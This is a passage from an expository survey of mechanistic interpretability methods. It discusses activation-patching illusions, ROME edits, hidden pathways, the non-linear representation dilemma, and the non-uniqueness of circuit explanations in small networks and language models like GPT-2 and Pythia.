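The same thing happens when a model recalls facts. For the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls correctly. For each pair, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they searched the MLP at each of many layers for a direction that would make the model give the second prompt's answer, "Rome", to the first prompt. The directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP did almost nothing.

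This result bears on a method called ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues designed to change a fact in a language model by editing the output weights of one MLP. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which adds a matrix built from just two vectors, *a* and *b*:

$$W' = W + a b^{\top}$$

For hidden activations *h*, the edit adds the vector *a*, multiplied by the number *b*·*h*, to the MLP's output. A patch along one direction also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, so for any such patch, there is an edit that does the same thing at the patched word. In that edit, *a* is the change that the patch makes to the MLP's output, and *b* is a vector for which *b*·*h* equals 1 for the original activations. Unlike the patch, the edit applies to every word, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

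They also started from real ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and constructed interventions on a single direction that closely approximated the edits. These interventions are slightly more general than a patch, because the direction can have any length and zero replaces the source value. Without the disconnected part, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

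Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The link to patching may explain this, because an edit can create a new route from the subject to the new answer without finding and overwriting the old one. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stored the fact. This is not an objection to ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to alter the model.

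### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

They argue in part that the test for an illusion also flags good directions. They apply it to unit 3 of the toy network, which does carry *x*. The output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 has no effect. The direction for unit 3, (0, 0, 1), therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching with the remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so unit 3 loses 80% of its effect and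 looks like an illusion.

This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one. This removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss even larger. After a patch along the rescaled remainder, the hidden units are 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because in a network with a single output number, every direction that affects the output has the same remainder apart from its length. The toy network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, so the example does not discredit the test for an MLP with 768 outputs. Wu and colleagues are still right that a direction the model uses can have a large disconnected part, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss the direction.

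They also object that the MLP direction barely works. It changes 4.2% of answers in a task that the model performs with over 90% accuracy, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They argue that the share of the gap removed can mislead, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap and changes no answers. The gaps in this experiment were much larger, and removing 46.7% of an average gap cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues point out that circuits usually spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter even if it cannot change the answer alone.

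Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this last point. They searched for the name order in many parts of GPT-2 small and scored each part by interchange intervention accuracy:

- The residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70%.
- The combined output of the layer 8 attention heads reached about 48%.
- Each layer 8 head by itself scored 0%, including the two that the published circuit identifies as important.
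- Those two heads together scored less than 20%.

They conclude that the signal is spread across the layer's heads. A single head may therefore be too small a unit for this variable. But a score of 0% can also mean that a head carries the signal too weakly to change the answer by itself, and interchange intervention accuracy can't distinguish this from carrying no signal.

Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each search used a single pair of facts, and the evaluation used the same pair. A direction that turns one particular "Paris" into "Rome" supports only the trivial high-level model "return the source's answer", and would probably not work for other facts. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which keeps the word "illusion" but says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

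The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a network count as real. If the toy network's hidden units are rotated into new coordinates, the mixed direction carries *x* to the output and the other two coordinates are disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues compare the network to *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two ways, and say that causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer either. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy example depends on the choice of coordinates. They also accept that the real MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP along the route, and because the effect appears even with random weights. Their argument assumes that the division into heads and MLPs is real, and they defend this by citing evidence that the two do different kinds of work.

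Whether to call the direction an illusion depends on what someone uses it to claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful intervention supports a claim about its effects under the tested conditions, but does not show that it has found the model's mechanism. Nobody disputes that patching the MLP direction shifts the model's scores. The claim that GPT-2 small uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names looks false, given the results for the whole layer and the random weights. An explanation based on this claim would predict the patch's effect but name a variable that the model does not use.

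### States the network never reaches

On ordinary inputs, the toy network's hidden units are always *x*, 0 and *x*. The patch along the mixed direction sets them to 3, 2 and 1, which no input can produce. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that real inputs create. This is true when one swaps a whole layer, but not a single direction.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that such departures are common. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point 1.41*r* from the centre, well outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found similar departures when they applied three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, to language models.

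An unnatural state isn't always a problem. Swapping unit 3 of the toy network gives 1, 0 and 5. No input produces this state either, but the output ignores unit 1, so the mismatch has no effect. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a departure from natural states "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They give an example with two classes of input, A and B, and three ReLU units whose sum decides the class. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to B's activations. For one of the two B inputs, this patch changes the answer to A only because it switches on a unit that is zero for every natural input of either class, so it doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. Whether such an unnatural activation is harmful also depends on the claim, since someone who only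 wants to control the output may not mind using a unit that natural inputs never activate.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the search that penalises differences between patched activations and natural activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that smaller differences make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

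Researchers don't normally know where hidden pathways are, so it is hard to measure how often searches exploit them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before. Switching the pathways off shows whether a patch relied on them.

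In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with three kinds of planted pathway that push individual units outside their usual range. The planted pathway produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful patches, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was below 8% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in one of the larger models. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a model's mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

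On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at catching these cases, because patches that succeeded through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each later MLP unit to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and checked how much of the model's preference disappeared. This reliably identified pathways that push single units out of range, but it often failed when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

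When they applied this check to unmodified models, they found almost no reliance on hidden pathways. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it flagged 0.3% of the successful patches from distributed alignment search and none from the other standard methods. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task. When they barred the search from using either the direction it would normally choose or the direction along which activations vary most, the check flagged 49 of 154 successful patches.

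These results are reassuring about the residual stream, where Liu and Chen patched and where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching. They do not settle the case of the layer 8 MLP, because Liu and Chen did not patch the hidden units inside an MLP. They also do not rule out unnatural combinations, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the patches that succeeded through planted pathways of that kind.

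Even a patch that uses the model's normal route may not reveal how two components interact. Suppose replacing a Name Mover head's output changes the gap between the names by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether the effect would still be 0.5 after a change to an S-Inhibition head. Two explanations can predict the same result for every single-head patch but different results when both heads change.

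Kadu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They changed an S-Inhibition head, then measured the Name Mover head's effect again, with its output either held at the original value or set to the replacement. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. For this pair of heads, the effect measured in isolation is almost the same as the effect measured after the other head changes. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

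## Fitting any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally restricts the alignment map to rotations of a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction allows any function that can be reversed to recover the original activations, however complicated it is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any such function is allowed, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task.

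### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, so it covers only swaps that use values some input really produces. Its assumptions are:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps complete information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one set of activations from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
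4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. It has a unit for each variable, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images, though not for networks that accept any real number as input. The second can fail because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network that includes GPT-2, satisfy it with probability one when their weights are random. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a network trained on the matching task and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to single out every word in its vocabulary, although this seems rare in practice.

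"Every algorithm" means every algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network, so the theorem does not allow fitting a sorting procedure to a network that adds. The assumptions do not restrict how the network computes those outputs.

### How the map does the algorithm's work

The proof constructs a suitable alignment map one layer at a time. As a small example, suppose we have any network that solves the matching task with 0s and 1s, and the algorithm is M, which compares each pair and then compares the results. We can number the 16 inputs by reading them as binary numbers, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 0, 0) is 4.

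The map gives each of the network's natural states three new coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and a spare. All three hold the input's number, so input 13 becomes (13, 13, 13). No information is lost, because different inputs produce different activations. A 13 in B1's coordinate is enough to work out that the first pair matches, so the coordinate counts as holding B1 = 1.

Now suppose we swap B1 from input 4 into the run on input 13. The coordinates become (4, 13, 13), which no input produces, so we can choose which network state the map converts them back into. The first pair of input 4 differs and so does the second pair of input 13, so M outputs "yes" after the swap. We choose a state from which the network also outputs "yes", and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. If we do the same for every other combination, interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

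The full proof handles infinite lists of inputs by using real numbers as labels, since there are enough of them to give every state a different label. There are also enough states to convert back into, because a slight change to a state doesn't change the network's answer.

To fit a different algorithm, we would keep the network and the labels and change only which states we choose. The network provides a record of the input and a way to produce each answer. The map contains everything in between, including the comparisons that the explanation attributes to the network.

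### Learning such maps in practice

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so a search can only swap whole units. The linear map is the usual rotation. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, a small neural network in which every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes this map more flexible.

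The networks for the matching task had three layers of 16 units and solved the task almost perfectly. Each map was trained on 1.28 million interventions and tested on 10,000 new ones. With rotations, the scores for M and for the model with only the first comparison fell sharply by the third layer, much as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer non-linear map, both scores were close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the separate comparisons are available early and disappear later therefore depends on allowing only rotations.

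The next experiment used networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these networks because they violate its fifth assumption. Even so, the most flexible map reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy in the first layer. This is possible because every test example swaps at least one variable, so the map can set a new state before the network finishes, and the network is never tested without this intervention. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

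The results for language models are starker. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to"). They intervened on half of the coordinates at the middle layer. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

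Only the two larger models learned the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, although the fit was worse than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of such small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

They followed the largest model through its training, in which its accuracy on the task starts to rise at around step 3,000:

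| Alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect at the end |

One natural interpretation is that the map has to do less of the computation as the model learns to do more of it. If so, researchers could report how complex a map has to be, which would be more informative than reporting only whether one exists. But complexity is an imperfect measure, because the small models were easier to align before training than after it.

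The most telling experiment uses networks whose algorithm is known. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. Writing *p*, *q* and *r* for "the first, second and third pair matches", there are two obvious ways to compute this:

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The first algorithm has *p* ∧ *q* and *q* ∧ *r* as its intermediate variables, and the second has *q* and *p* ∨ *r*. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in fixed units of the second layer, and others to hold the second algorithm's. Then they froze the networks and tested both explanations on both.

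With rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in networks trained on the first algorithm and about 0.65 in those trained on the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, and each algorithm fitted both kinds of network. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score under a flexible map which of two decompositions a network uses, even when its designers built one of them in.

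### Where the maps were hard to find

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. Their description fits three other cases but is wrong about the main results above, where such networks learned the maps well.

All three kinds of map scored about 50% on the matching-task algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. The non-linear map scored no higher than 55% even on the 1.28 million examples it was trained on, but when it was trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those 1,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to fit the complicated function that the proof requires.

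The network's activations help to explain why. In the first layer, the researchers found that the closest states for inputs with different comparison results were about 19 times as far apart as the closest states for different inputs with the same results. In the third layer, the ratio was about 45. The network has therefore nearly erased the differences between objects when those differences don't affect the comparisons. A map would have to magnify what remains of them, so here the difficulty does reflect something about how the network works.

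In the second case, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. No map they tried worked for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The remaining failure was in one of five training runs of that model, where no map fitted although the model had learned the task. The researchers suspect they had not tuned the search well enough.

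### The older triviality arguments

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two sequences agree. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock passes through three physical states as it warms up, and a program passes through states A, B and A. If we map the rock's first and third states to A and its second to B, the rock counts as running the program on this account.

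David Chalmers answered that a program's state has several components. To run the program, a system must have a part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because the mapping describes only what happened to it, not what would have happened if one part had been different.

Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because it meets Chalmers's conditions that the algorithm's variables have separate coordinates and that changing one has the effect the algorithm predicts. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claims, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task and so would not cover a rock.

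Chalmers's answer needs a standard for what counts as a part, which means deciding which maps to allow. One could object that the coordinates in the proof are not parts in his sense, because each depends on the whole layer and records the whole input. But requiring parts to be separate physical components would also exclude the rotation that revealed M in the trained matching network.

### Separating implementation from explanation

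Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. For the same reason that they say M* runs M, they accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is arbitrarily complex. Any such map gives control over the network, at least in principle, so they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm one chooses.

They consider two ways to rule out contrived maps. The first admits only variables that are "natural" in some metaphysical sense, and the second starts with an independent theory of which internal states represent something. Both require more than an account of what would happen under interventions, so they keep the minimal notion of implementation and place the stricter demands on explanation.

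As they argued about M*, a good explanation must also help predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further training, especially because researchers often can't say where a task such as summarising a text begins and ends. The predictions are likely to hold if the variables are "native to how the system works", but very unlikely to hold if the variables exist only through an elaborate map. They also cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, which makes a simple algorithm a better guide to unfamiliar cases. Jing Huang and colleagues have found that variables located with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

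This moves the problem of aptness but doesn't solve it. If an algorithm can be fitted to a network this easily, the fact that the network implements M no longer implies that M's steps are the network's own. Mechanistic faithfulness then has to come from the restrictions on the map. Claims about what a network represents face the same problem. If a state represents something whenever it has the right causal role, unrestricted maps would let a network represent the variables of every algorithm that fits it.

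### Whether generalisation picks out the right map

The experiment with new names supports the reply. A map fitted to a random language model stopped working when the names changed, while one fitted to the trained model kept working. A researcher who required the map to work on new names would have rejected the spurious explanation.

But the matching task shows that testing on new inputs is not always enough. The score of over 80% on random networks comes from test inputs the map had not seen. The random networks don't compare the pairs, so the map must have learned to do it. A flexible map is also a trained neural network, and it can generalise by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard need a test of whether the explanation predicts what the network does when the map is not involved. The claim that a random network runs M fails that test, because M solves the task and the network performs at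 chance.

The networks with three pairs are a harder case. Both algorithms give the correct answer to every possible input, so no new input for that task can favour one of them, but damage to the network could. In a network that stores *q* and *p* ∨ *r*, a fault that fixes *q* at 0 makes the answer "no" on every input. In a network that stores *p* ∧ *q* and *q* ∧ *r*, a fault that fixes one of them at 0 leaves the other working, so the network still outputs "yes" on some inputs. Further training might also affect the two kinds of network differently. The reply can therefore separate the right decomposition from the wrong one, but only with evidence from changes to the network itself, and interchange interventions through a flexible map don't provide that evidence.

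The reply also gives little help at the start of a search. Predictive success can confirm that a proposed variable is native to a network, but researchers have to decide which maps to try before they have any predictions to check.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits, and there is no principled place to draw the line in between. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

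Sutter and colleagues' own results give linear maps some support. Rotations picked out the right algorithm in the networks with three pairs, and their scores followed the language model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say these results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

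The evidence against linear maps is mixed. The clearest case is the small networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern. In larger language models, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. But linear maps may still handle curved arrangements, since a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, and the whole plane can then be swapped. In a model trained on the game Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear representation of the board, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet shown a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable. For such models, the risk of missing something with linear maps seems real but modest.

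A bigger worry is that linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that connect two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Its example is a nonsensical grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man … is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman … are").

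Suppose a layer has a coordinate *d*, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a coordinate *s*, which produces a singular verb when negative and a plural verb when positive. Both subjects are singular, so *s* is −1 for both. Now define new coordinates *z* = *d* + *s* and *w* = *d*:

| | *d* | *s* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "woman" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "man" with *z* from "woman" | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

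The swap makes *s* positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are", as the nonsensical rule predicts. The best rotation of *d* and *s* would move *s* only as far as 0, because a rotation can't stretch one direction relative to another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

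In Pythia-1b, they found such a map for the nonsensical rule by rotating the activations and then allowing any invertible linear map on just two coordinates. Their other case is more plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods treats this carry as a variable that a language model might use. The researchers could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations alone, but they could with the slightly more flexible map. When they replaced the carry for 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81.

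The model doesn't seem to use what the map found. Removing the two coordinates left its accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after removing random pairs. That is only suggestive, because models can compensate for a missing component. But the researchers could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which wouldn't happen in any sensible method of addition. The problem resembles the mixed direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, except that here the direction that steers the output need not be dormant on ordinary inputs.

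Limiting maps to linear ones is therefore neither always necessary nor always sufficient. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, propose a different restriction. They start with a network's coordinates already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. They find that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it recodes each block separately, in any reversible way, and then at most rearranges the coordinates. The recoding within a block need not be linear.

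Mixing blocks can cause problems because setting one variable to a constant may no longer fix a single variable in the new coordinates, as in the translation of M* into M. Zaghw and colleagues note that a map may mix blocks and still preserve a particular abstraction, so mixing is a warning sign rather than proof of an error. Their result also assumes that the right blocks are already known, but in a trained network the search for an alignment map is supposed to find them.

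## Many explanations of one tiny network

Rival explanations can also arise without elaborate alignment maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation, then counted how many passed the field's tests. They borrowed their question from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine a single set of parameter values. They asked whether a network's behaviour determines a single explanation in the same way.

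### Two routes to an explanation

Interpretability researchers generally use one of two strategies. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Kevin Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In "what-then-where", they write down an algorithm that would produce the behaviour and then look for its variables inside the network, as in distributed alignment search.

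The main example is a network that learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has a handful of hidden units and the task has only four possible inputs, so Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively for explanations. For the circuit-first strategy, they went through the possible subsets of the network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways of assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit of a circuit so that each gate agreed with its unit's activations. For the algorithm-first strategy, they listed logical formulas for XOR, tried to match the variables of each formula to units in the network, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

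| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithm first | Perfect matches between an algorithm and part of the network | 159 |

The circuit-first strategy therefore gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The algorithm-first strategy gives only 159 matches, but these are more troubling because they have already passed the intervention test. Several algorithms fitted the network, and a single algorithm could fit it in more than one place. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The ambiguity persisted when Méloux and colleagues varied the task, the training and the amount of noise.

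### Two readings of the same units

Some of the ambiguity comes from deciding when a unit counts as "on". An activation can be any number, but a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues show that the same unit can be read as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) under one cut-off and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) under another.

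We can see how this produces two complete explanations by building a small XOR network by hand. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 6 - 3a - 2b$$

| Inputs | *a* | *b* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If we set the cut-off at 0.5 for both units, *a* is NAND, *b* is OR, and the output is 1 when both units are on. The network then seems to check that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one is 1. If we set the cut-off at 1.5, *a* is NOR, *b* is AND, and the output is 1 when both units are off. The network then seems to rule out the cases where both inputs are 0 or both are 1. Both explanations agree with every activation on every input and give the right answer.

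An interchange intervention can distinguish the NAND and NOR explanations. The base inputs 0 and 0 give *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and the source inputs 0 and 1 give *a* = 1. Putting that value of *a* into the base run gives *y* = 6 − 3 − 0 = 3, which counts as 1 because it is above 0.5. Under the NAND explanation, *a* is on in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. Under the NOR explanation, the swap turns *a* off, which correctly predicts that the output becomes 1. The NAND explanation correctly predicts the result of swapping *a* in only six of the 16 combinations of base and source. The NOR explanation is right in all 16, and it is also right about every swap of *b*.

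This network therefore does not combine NAND with OR, although observing its ordinary activations could not show this. Interventions might also rule out many of the 45,500 circuit-first explanations. But the 159 algorithm-first matches show that interventions do not always reduce the candidates to one.

### Whether larger models are less ambiguous

Rival explanations also exist in language models, where an explanation can be tested on far more inputs than the tiny network's four. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, and they share only 96. Each chooses the right name 100% of the time when every connection outside it is set to zero. Chen and colleagues repeated the search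 until they had 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they added circuits. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and they could remove any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

They distinguish this from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which do little until someone disables the main heads. They think several mechanisms for the same task coexist while the model runs normally. Their own figures leave some doubt about this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit may need the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when most of the model is disabled. A search over so many connections might assemble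 a working circuit that plays no such role in the intact model.

Other explanations that seem to compete each account for part of the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that requires the model to think of Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, before answering with the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small language model and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this example one about the film's main character. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, the full group switched the preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone.

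The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when the model only slightly prefers the right answer, any half of the group may be enough to change its answer. This may be why one change appears to have two explanations. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was weak and in only four of the 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data.

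Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, with common words in some searches and rarer words in others, and repeated each search three times, producing 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which could suggest that the models copy them in different ways.

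Further tests gave no reliable evidence of this. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also worked. Repeated searches with the same kind of words produced different circuits too, so the differences seem to come largely from the search, which has to choose among connections that can stand in for each other. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected both mechanisms.

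Differences between circuits may not always be this harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* accepts that explanations need not be unique and also compares alternative circuits by what they do, but it finds that its circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Counting circuits therefore reveals little about how many mechanisms a model has, so researchers have to test whether the circuits can replace each other.

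### One true decomposition or several

Méloux and colleagues say that researchers who only want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Those who want to understand the network have more reason to worry about these results. Their conference poster sets out three responses: tighten the criteria for explanations, stop expecting a unique explanation, or accept that interpretability has a limit here. Tightening the criteria could mean requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

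In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the task as carving a network "at its joints", a phrase from Plato that means dividing something into its natural parts. They argue that the components engineers build into a network are not its natural parts. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across more than one layer. They add that causal formalisms have not yet supplied a standard set of parts, and suggest looking for one in theories of why networks generalise to new data. They concede that researchers can make progress with confused concepts in the meantime.

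Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single idealised account, using a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Satellite navigation depends on the theory of relativity, and its success would be a miracle if relativity were not at least roughly true. Trained networks also accurately predict data they have never seen, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' internal representations correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong.

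The XOR networks are a weak counterexample to this, because an explanation can easily fit by coincidence when there are only four inputs and a few units. The argument is more convincing for an explanation that correctly predicts a large model's activations on thousands of new inputs. Even then, it only supports the claim that the explanation is roughly true. Other explanations could be roughly true as well, so showing that one is unique would take a further argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and they accept that the right scale depends on the interpreter's goals. Their position therefore allows many acceptable descriptions of a single target.

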